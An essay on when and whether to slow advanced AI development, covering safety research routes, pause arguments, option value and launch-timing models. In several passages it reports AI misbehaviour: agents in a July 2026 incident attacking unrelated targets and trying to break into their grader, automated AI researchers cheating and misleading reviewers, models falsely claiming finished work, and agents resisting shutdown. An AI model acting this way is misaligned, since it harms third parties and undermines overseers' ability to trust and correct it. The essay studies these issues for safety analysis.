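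Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this route through its Safeguarded AI programme, but the theory has not stayed ahead of the systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems and put the effort into mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now describes a toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" would produce formally verified work, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page expects the first applications to be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. The programme might have shown how to get guarantees without relying on frontier models, but it now plans to use those models to do much of the work.

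The third route is the theory of agents, which studies idealised decision-makers before anyone builds real ones. One example is the shutdown problem. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and 0 if somebody switches it off. It has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers give it more than 10 points for being off, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they give it exactly 10, both outcomes score the same, so it has no reason to keep the switch working. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem formally in 2015 without finding a satisfactory solution.

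This kind of theory has been better at predicting problems than at solving them. Theorists argued years ago that agents with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, and Bengio and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which AI models with unfinished objectives resisted shutdown. The theorists predicted this correctly without having such models to study, but knowing about the problem a decade early did not produce a design that avoids it.

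### What weaker models could not show

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants to slow frontier AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that the pause some people asked for in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

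The comparison is partly fair. If models in 2023 could not recognise a test, nobody could have measured how recognising one changes their behaviour. Still, by studying bacteria, biologists learned a great deal about mechanisms that humans share with them, including much of how genes switch on and off, though not about human psychology. Whether a pause in 2023 would have been wasted therefore depends on how much weak and strong models have in common, which Amodei does not try to measure.

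Two recent experiments tested whether methods developed on small models also work on larger ones, with different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) developed training methods on small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a method that did very well on a small open model brought no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic tried only one idea on that model and used a simple scoring method. Together, the results suggest that methods developed on small models can work on moderately larger ones but shouldn't be relied on to work on much larger ones.

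The strongest argument for studying capable systems comes from the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei describes it, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task without being asked to. They acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", in which some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and they tried to break into the program that was grading them. A theorist could have predicted that an AI would try to get at its grader, but it is much harder to see how anyone could have predicted the self-sacrifice or observed it in models too weak to coordinate.

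The incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. The case for learning from real systems depends on a period in which they are capable enough to show what goes wrong but too weak to do irreversible harm, and the incident shows that such a period exists. It may be short, though. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, researchers have little time to learn from real systems before failures become too damaging to risk.

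### When an hour of safety work is worth most

Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, explained more generally why some safety work should come late and some early in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Somebody who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that it was the wrong one, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 might plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

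Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they come:

- Course setting. A field that is heading the wrong way wastes less if it turns round early.
- Self-improvement. Training pays off over all the years that remain, so people should get it at the start.
- Growth. An early hour spent recruiting could produce a hundred later hours, because some recruits go on to recruit others.

Ord's fourth reason for an early start is serial depth. Some steps cannot begin until earlier ones are finished, just as builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Suppose a research programme needs 60 person-years of work, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes ten years. Six people could finish it in ten years if they divided the work perfectly. Six hundred people would also need ten years, because most of them would be waiting for someone else's result. If advanced AI is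 five years away, the programme will not be finished in time, however many people are hired.

Faster researchers would shorten the ten-year chain, even though more researchers would not. If half of the chain is thinking, and AI does that thinking ten times as fast, the chain shrinks to five and a half years, five of which are experiments that can't be sped up. Ord was less sure of serial depth than of his other reasons, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. The chain is also hard to identify in advance, because researchers don't know how many steps the solution has until they find it.

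Ord's account partly answers Amodei's question about what anyone would have done with a pause in 2023. People could have trained researchers, built institutions and argued about which problems to work on, none of which needs a capable model. Six months, the minimum that the open letter asked for, is a short time for that work, but field-building can go well even in a year when experiments are unpromising. Ord also assumed that most of the danger from AI was 25 to 35 years off, and he recommended a decade of such groundwork before the main effort moved to specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so by his reasoning the balance should by now have shifted towards direct work on the systems.

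### Which technology comes first

A related idea is differential technological development, a term Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready first. A vaccine that arrives a year before a new virus saves far more lives than the same vaccine a year after it. The order matters, and people can change it by speeding up the vaccine as well as by delaying the virus.

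The standard objection is that safety research also makes AI more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this technique, which turned awkward text predictors into chatbots that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Bengio and colleagues now consider it a source of danger because it rewards a model for its effect on the people who judge it. Their own design, Scientist AI, could presumably help make AI more capable too, since LawZero expects it to generate hypotheses and speed up research in fields including AI safety and medicine.

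Whether a project helps depends on how much it speeds up safety research and how much it speeds up dangerous AI. Suppose safety research would be ready in ten years and dangerous AI in eight, a gap of two years. A project that brings safety research forward by two years and dangerous AI by six months cuts the gap to six months. One that brings safety research forward by six months and dangerous AI by a year widens the gap to two and a half years, even though it succeeded as safety research. Nobody can calculate these numbers precisely for real projects. But the objection is an argument for choosing projects carefully, and it would count against all safety research only if projects typically widened the gap.

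Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the safety research that AI systems could do into experiments, conceptual work and the direct improvement of particular systems. An AI needs very nearly the same abilities to run safety experiments as to run capability experiments, so he thinks automated safety experiments will come anyway and that speeding them up isn't a priority. He would rather people worked on what the experiments should measure. He thinks automating conceptual work looks more useful, but calls it "somewhat fraught" because it too could contribute to dangerous technologies.

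### A burst of progress at the end

If late work sees the problem most clearly, the best time of all might be just after AGI exists and before anyone launches it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds this into his models. He expects a "safety windfall" when researchers can finally study the real system and use its abilities in their work, and he divides the progress into phases:

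| Phase | How long it lasts | Assumed pace of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Until AGI is available | Moderate, with only theory and weaker systems to study |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very fast, as researchers test and alter the real system |
| 2b | About a year | Fast, with the easiest gains gone but advanced AI tools to help |
| 2c | Several years | Back to roughly the pace of Phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinitely | Very slow, mostly fundamental research |

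In the model, safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year within a phase, so a fraction (1 − g)^t is left after t years. The fractions left after each phase are multiplied together. In a hypothetical example, the risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives, and safety work then reduces it at a yearly rate of 80 percent for three months, 50 percent for one year, and 20 percent for three years. The risk falls to 13.4 percent after three months, 6.7 percent a year later, and 3.4 percent after the next three years. If safety work in Phase 2d then removes 2 percent of the remaining risk each year, the risk takes another 34 years to halve.

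If the risk fell by a steady 20 percent a year, with no windfall, it would still be 15.1 percent after those first fifteen months, more than twice as high. A short stop at the end therefore looks attractive with the windfall but much less so without it.

These rates are Bostrom's assumptions, set separately for each of eight scenarios, and the optimal delays he calculates depend on them. His reasons are sensible, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from its blueprint, and people usually solve the easiest problems first. But the size and length of the burst are guesses.

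Experience with current models gives only mixed support to the idea that researchers learn quickly once they have capable systems. The July incident fits that idea, but Anthropic's risk ratings got worse during 2026 even though its monitoring improved, because each new model was more capable than the last. Bostrom's windfall depends on developers staying with one system long enough to make it safe, and so far they have mostly moved on to the next. Studying the real system may also mislead researchers if it can detect when people are studying it.

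A burst of research may not solve the hardest problems. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. They warn that some failures may appear only when an AI works for days at a time, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. One week-long run takes as long as 336 half-hour ones. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so safety could improve and still fall behind capabilities.

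People who study this professionally disagree on how much the first year or two of a slowdown would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project responds to a second essay that Amodei published at the end of November. He reads Amodei as thinking that the right choices could make the risks "very small" even if only the United States slows down. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up the research. In the invented example above, the first fifteen months cut the risk by two thirds, to 6.7 percent, which is still far from very small.

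### AI systems as safety researchers

Half of Bostrom's windfall comes from AI doing the safety work, and there is more evidence for that half. In 2025, AI systems mostly helped with parts of the work. Petri, an auditing tool from that year, for example, uses one model to test another in simulated situations that might bring out bad behaviour. By 2026, models were proposing ideas, running the experiments and building on the results.

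The April 2026 experiment at Anthropic studied a stand-in for the problem of supervising AI that is smarter than people. It tested whether a strong model taught by a weaker one can surpass its teacher. The score is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes, (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher), where the ceiling is how well the student would do if it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a further five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that it had not been developed for, but it then failed to help the production model.

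Automating safety research matters because, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Automation could also speed up work that has to be done in sequence, because a model might finish each experiment overnight.

In August, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a broader job. For each of the ten bad behaviours, five copies of the model spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods and trying them on a small model. A method scored zero if it failed to improve the small model's results on even one of the main safety tests, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities. The best methods also worked on a test that the copies had never seen. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to think of a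 method. The AI beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that the humans worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

That comparison favors the AI, as the paper acknowledges. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI's figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to do well by chance. More strikingly, starting the AI from a human idea made no difference to how well it did.

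The paper's last experiment is closest to what the companies hope for. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full training. The score covers only the ten behaviours the researchers chose to measure, so the result does not show that a weaker model can align a stronger one in general.

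The AIs doing the research also cheated sometimes. In April, one noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to ignore its teacher. In August, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the AI resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its methods. None of the cheats became a reported result. Chen and colleagues add that their models were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure does not show how well monitoring would work against a model that was.

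### The circularity objection

If people use AI to find out whether AI is safe, they seem to need a trustworthy AI before they start. The usual plan tries to avoid this problem by going in small steps. People check that the first generation of AIs that do research is not secretly working against them. That generation helps check the second, which helps check the third, and so on up to superintelligence.

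Mistakes can accumulate along such a chain. If each step has a 3 percent chance of passing a dangerous system as safe, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten steps is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent. The real pattern would probably be worse, because the last systems in the chain would be the most dangerous and the hardest for people to check.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that the plan could fail even if no AI is scheming to sabotage it. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear right answers, but people are systematically bad at judging the results of tasks that don't. This matters especially when deciding what a laboratory result implies about behaviour in the real world, and when combining many pieces of evidence that might all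 have the same flaw.

AI could make such errors harder to find. Developers train it on human approval, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones that human reviewers miss. It also makes mistakes that no human would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that designs a test for scheming and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so ten favourable reports from them may be little better as evidence than one. Current models are also not reliably honest about hard tasks. The paper cites developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29 percent of the time.

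Human scientists make bad judgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but argue that people deciding on a launch could not safely be wrong for decades, as the physicists could.

The objection is much weaker for work that people can check without trusting whoever did it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends giving even untrustworthy AI the tasks that have a measurable score, and leaving people to decide which scores are worth raising. The August experiment worked roughly this way. This approach cannot settle whether a technique will keep working on smarter models, because no one has a score for that yet. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do this kind of conceptual work well, the alignment problem would be more or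 less solved. Until then, each new generation of AI raises the question of whether the old methods still work or people have just been lucky so far.

Mathematical proof is the clearest case of work that people can use without trusting whoever produced it. A small program can check a proof, so the agents in ARIA's programme could be useful even if they were dishonest. But no program can check that the specification matches what people meant, so if an AI writes the specification too, people still have to trust the AI.

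## The case for waiting

If researchers can still learn how to make advanced AI safer before anyone launches it, there is a simple argument for letting them do so first:

1. Building advanced AI now would carry a substantial risk of irreversible catastrophe.
2. More safety work would lower that risk.
3. Waiting for that work would cost less than the reduction in risk is worth.
4. People are able to wait.

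If all four premises are true, people should wait, though not forever. Once another year of waiting loses more than it gains, the third premise is false and the argument no longer supports delay. The fourth premise concerns politics and enforcement, so someone could accept the other three and still think a halt is hopeless. The first three concern risk, research and value, and each faces a serious objection.

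### Whether the risk is substantial

Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, supports the first premise by comparing AI with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Browne writes that today's leading AI scientists have no calculation showing that the risk is negligible, and see no technical means of controlling AI that is more intelligent than people.

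These scientists' estimates of the danger differ enormously, though Browne writes as if they agreed. A sceptic can fairly say that nobody should halt a valuable technology because of a guess.

A person who doesn't know whom to believe cannot simply adopt the lowest estimate of the risk from advanced AI. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that the optimists are right and the risk is 0.01 percent, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2 percent. To get below 1 percent, she would have to be about 95 percent sure that the optimists are right. Whether 2 percent is "substantial" depends on what people would have to give up to reduce it.

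### Whether more work would lower it

Some models of AI timing assume the second premise. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats AGI as an investment that a company can make now or later. The model assumes a learning rate above zero, so the chance that the system is aligned rises with the time spent on safety research.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* instead considers a learning rate of zero, meaning that safety research achieves nothing. Besides step hazard, the danger of each advance, there is "state hazard", the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world at all, which builds up month by month. With no benefit from safety research, developers who slow down take the same steps but spend longer at each dangerous level. In the paper's scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's numbers, AI goes from fully automating software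 engineering to outperforming the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, and making developers do their research with older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

The result reverses if safety research works about as well as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, which the paper translates into removing 8.3 percent of all later hazard each month. The value of one month's pause is then

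(rate of learning × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still.

At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. Pausing for a year at the start and moving the computing power used for capability research to safety research would reduce the probability from 75 to 15 percent. By month 16, pausing for another month at the usual level of safety research does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the climb remains.

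This favours pausing early, whereas Bostrom's "safety windfall" favours pausing late. The disagreement is partly about whether what researchers learn early still applies later. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the scenario, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by then, the best time to begin the pause moves to the tenth month.

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In some experiments, AI systems have reduced deception and flattery in other models, but nobody knows how much those behaviours contribute to the risk. The second premise is still probably true, because developers keep finding and fixing errors in how they train and monitor their models, and it would be strange if this work had no effect. But the effect could be anywhere from trivial to enormous, and the length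 of a sensible delay depends on its size.

### What lost time is worth

The third premise compares what is gained by waiting with what is lost, and the best-known philosophical argument for it begins like an argument for hurrying. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. By this estimate, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

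Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care much more about safety than speed, because a delay only postpones the start of that future, while an existential catastrophe would destroy it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth "a delay of over 10 million years".

The paper shows no calculation beyond remarking that galaxies last for billions of years, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a successful civilisation would produce value at a steady rate for L years. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/L of that value, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds one hundredth of it. The two are equal when D = L/100, which is 10 million years if L is one billion. More exactly, if the initial chance of success is P, the break-even delay is 0.01L/(P + 0.01). For the same L, that is at least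 10 million years, and nearly 20 million if P is one half. The paper's figure is therefore correct on its assumptions, and even conservative.

The same arithmetic prices a single year. It costs a billionth of the future, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. (People often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. As the reference entry *Astronomical waste* points out, the phrase originally meant the much smaller loss from delay.)

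One objection is that an AI that replaced humanity might fill the galaxies with worthwhile lives of its own, so the catastrophe would not destroy everything of value. It would still matter for the people it killed, but it would be a smaller loss on a view that counts all possible lives equally. Even if the AI's future were worth half as much as humanity's in expectation, though, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 5 million years.

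A more damaging objection is that humanity might still go extinct after a successful launch. If the risk of extinction afterwards were 0.1 percent a year, humanity could expect to survive for about a thousand years rather than a billion. Reducing the launch risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only about ten years. The case for a delay of millions of years assumes that humanity will be almost completely safe once it gets through this danger.

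The argument also depends on counting people who may never exist. Someone who counts only people now alive has to weigh the deaths that occur during a delay against the lower risk, and Bostrom accepted in 2003 that such a person would put more weight on speed. In 2026, he calculated launch dates by counting only existing people and left the impersonal analysis for later. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that this calculation leaves out living people's concern for future generations, which he shares.

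### The best moment to launch

On an impersonal view the lost time hardly matters, so the main cost of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. A short model shows how to balance this against the risk from AI. Let r be the background risk of existential catastrophe per year, and let p(T) be the chance that a launch after T years ends in catastrophe. Assume that a successful launch removes the background risk, and that safety work lowers p at a proportional rate k from its present value p₀, so that p(T) = p₀e^(−kT). Things go well only if humanity survives until the launch and the launch succeeds. The probability of both is

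S(T) = e^(−rT) × (1 − p(T)).

Differentiating gives the effect of waiting slightly longer:

dS/dT = e^(−rT) × [kp − r(1 − p)].

Here kp is the rate at which safety work is lowering the launch risk. The other term, r(1 − p), is the rate at which background catastrophes take away launches that would have succeeded. Waiting helps as long as kp is the larger of the two. They are equal when

p = r/(r + k),

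and p falls to that level after T = (1/k) × ln(p₀(r + k)/r) years. If p₀ is already below it, the best time is now.

Suppose the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, launching advanced AI today carries a 50 percent risk, and safety progress cuts that launch risk by 10 percent a year. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, which takes 10 × ln(50.5), or about 39 years. The chance that things go well is then 95 percent, compared with 50 percent for launching today and 81 percent for launching after ten years. The exact date matters little, since launching at year 30 or year 50 lowers the 95 percent chance by less than a percentage point.

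A higher background risk shortens the wait, as the table shows for the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress:

| Background risk per year | Risk at the best launch | Best wait | Chance things go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 39 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years | 77% |
| 5% | 33% | 4 years | 54% |
| 10% | 50% | None | 50% |

The rate of safety progress matters just as much. If research reduces the risk by 1 percent a year instead of 10, the best wait is 170 years, and people should then accept a 9 percent risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that research removes 8.3 percent of the danger every month, and at that rate the best wait is about six years. But if research reduces the risk by no more than 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is zero, because at a starting risk of 50 percent the background danger adds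 at least as much risk as research removes.

Damon Binder published this model in 2021, and Bostrom describes it as "minimalist". Binder's general rule is that people should launch once the proportional growth rate of the chance of success is no higher than the background risk. In the notation above, the threshold is kp/(1 − p) = r, which matches the earlier rule. With the same values, 0.1 percent for r and 10 percent for k, Binder also gets a p of about 1 percent.

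Binder noticed that a government may worry more about its own destruction than about humanity's, and so face a higher r. If it puts that danger at 1 percent a year, it will want to launch once the AI risk is down to 9 percent, some 22 years before the best moment for humanity. If researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5, the government will launch, although everyone else would be better off if it kept working until the risk was 1 percent. In that situation, a real advance in safety could raise the chance of catastrophe.

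Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known estimates of the background risk. His figures for everything except AI, mostly engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has foreseen, add up to roughly 9 percent over a century, or about 0.1 percent a year. These are one careful person's judgements, and they may be too high for this purpose, because r should include only dangers a successful launch would remove. If nuclear war would be just as likely after a launch, for example, waiting would not add to that risk.

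The third premise is weakest if r rises during the delay. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a major war. A halt that left such systems in use would leave the world exposed to these dangers until the halt ended.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, launching immediately at a 50 percent risk of catastrophe is justified only if the background risk, r, is at least 10 percent a year. At that rate, humanity would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If the starting risk from AI is 5 percent, however, a background risk of about 0.5 percent a year is enough. That is five times the figure derived from Ord, but it is not absurd in a world of cheap bioweapons. The third premise is therefore strong for people who think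 the danger from AI is high, but much less secure for those who put it at a few percent.

### What people could learn by waiting

The model fixes a launch date in advance, but people who wait can also change their minds. Economists worked out the value of this flexibility in two papers about the environment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows its value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who spare the forest can still build the road later, whereas destroying the forest is irreversible. Henry proved that decision makers who treat the average of the possible outcomes as certain will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

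An example with two periods shows why. On an arbitrary scale, let a successful launch be worth 100, no launch 0, and a catastrophe −300. The system has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of having a fatal flaw. Launching now is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

This is better than never launching, so the launch passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Now suppose that people could wait for one period, which would reduce the value of success to 90, and that researchers would find out in the meantime whether the flaw exists. If it does, nobody launches. Waiting is worth

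0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0 = 72.

If people waited, learned nothing and launched anyway, the result would be worth only 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 300 = 12. The difference between 72 and 12 is the option value, which is what the information is worth to people who can still choose not to launch. This value of 60 equals the expected loss from the catastrophe they avoid.

Option value is never negative, because people who learn something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. Fisher (1997) gives a short proof in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. He also shows that option value is equivalent to the value of postponing a business investment, which works like a financial option to buy a share later at a set price.

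Waiting is not always right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a critic who had confused option value with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. In the example, suppose that a delay reduced the value of success from 100 to 20, perhaps because a war was likely in the meantime. Waiting would then be worth 0.8 × 20 = 16, less than the 20 from launching now. The option value would still be positive, but smaller than the loss from the delay.

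Imperfect information can also justify waiting. In the earlier case where success after waiting is worth 90, waiting beats launching now if the researchers' test catches at least one in seven flawed systems and never rejects a sound one. That is a low requirement, but a test might not meet it if the system can recognise that it is being tested. A false pass could also make things worse if it led people to launch a system they would otherwise not have launched.

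A more basic difficulty is that people can learn a forest's value while it stands, but they may discover an AI system's dangers only by building it. Fisher and Hanemann call the first case independent learning and the second dependent learning. They concede that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn the consequences of an irreversible development only by developing. Their example is oil off the California coast, where nobody knows whether a field is worth exploiting until somebody drills. Biologists, by contrast, can study the medicinal value of rare plants without clearing the land.

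Researchers can answer some AI safety questions through theory, without building new systems, but some failures appear only in capable ones. Fisher and Hanemann argue in their reply to their critic that what matters is how much development it takes to get the information. An oil company, for example, drills a few exploratory wells before it builds the whole field. By the same reasoning, the need to learn from capable AI may justify building and testing precursors in confinement, but it does not justify a launch unless the last important facts can be learned only by launching. In that case, waiting will not reveal them, and people have to decide whether to take the remaining gamble or never launch.

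### Precaution when both choices are dangerous

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, presents option value as a more formal version of the precautionary principle. In the form governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

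The precautionary principle is sensible in that it lets governments act without proof that AI will cause a catastrophe. But it gives little guidance if inaction could also be catastrophic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the principle are paralysing, because every option, including inaction, carries risks, and the principle therefore forbids them all. For example, if regulators keep a new drug off the market because it might be dangerous, some patients may die of the disease it would have cured.

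The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). In his version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only if they lack reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Advanced AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well. It is doubtful that people care little about the possible gains, since a cure for a fatal illness matters a great deal to someone who has the illness. Delay also doesn't guarantee an acceptable outcome. During the wait, humanity might succumb to an engineered pandemic that a safe superintelligence could have stopped, and a halt meant to be temporary might become permanent. The OECD describes a similar problem with climate change, where acting early can waste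 money that can't be recovered and waiting can allow irreversible warming.

Defenders of delay can reply that people can review a delay every year and end it, but they cannot recall a launch. This advantage disappears if a catastrophe happens during the delay.

A usable form of the principle would therefore compare the two dangers. People should put off an irreversible and possibly catastrophic step as long as research could still produce information that changes the decision, and each further year is expected to reduce the danger of the step by more than it increases other dangers. Those who want to launch would have to show that one of these conditions no longer holds. If ignorance cannot be resolved, as the OECD puts it, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". Governments could apply this version, whereas a rule against taking any chance of extinction would forbid both launch and delay.

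### The long reflection

Some philosophers would extend the wait beyond safety research. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first protect itself from existential catastrophe and then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best. He and William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. MacAskill discusses it in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he worries that one generation could permanently fix its values in place.

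Even a technically safe superintelligence, one that did exactly as it was told, could make the mistakes of whoever instructed it permanent. Many people in 1700 held views on slavery and the rights of women that are now widely rejected. Some present views may be just as mistaken, which is a reason to avoid settling moral questions permanently.

The order of the steps matters because a thousand years of reflection would carry a 63 percent chance of catastrophe at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, but about a 1 percent chance at 0.001 percent a year. This order also limits how far the idea supports delaying AI. If humanity needs superintelligence to become that safe, most of the reflection has to come after the launch, and the task beforehand is to make sure the launch leaves the big questions open.

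The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in a 2021 essay, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Postponing irreversible choices for centuries would require stopping everyone who wanted to go ahead, and Hanson thinks that would take something like a world government. Such a government could itself become permanent, the kind of outcome the reflection is supposed to prevent. Discussion alone probably wouldn't settle much either, since people have often changed their moral views by living in new ways rather than by debating them.

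MacAskill accepts that a full long reflection is unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate. A modest approximation would keep several societies free to try different ways of living and avoid giving any one group the power to decide for all of them.

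## The case for accepting more risk sooner

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from old age and disease. At that rate, some 2.4 billion people would die during the 39-year wait that came out best in the impersonal model. Those deaths did not affect the result, because the model counted only whether humanity survives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts them. He takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who exist now, and works out which launch date would be best for those people.

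Bostrom told one reader that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complicated ethics, which is easier to study one piece at a time. He also ignores possibilities he calls "arcane", for example that people live in a computer simulation.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which several critics of AI development have used, because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe. His patient has severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, her risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and she can expect to live only several more months. She may die during the operation, but if it succeeds, she will have many more years in better health. She can also wait for a more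 skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die eventually if nobody builds it. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so not building it is dangerous for them too.

The surgery comparison fits a single person better than it fits humanity. If the patient refuses surgery and dies, her children live on, whereas a failed AI launch would kill them too. She also decides only for herself.

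### The break-even risk

In the simplest version of the argument, the only choices are to launch superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years (1/0.0007). He also assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

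If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If life after a launch were also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would be 98.6 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, it would be 33 percent.

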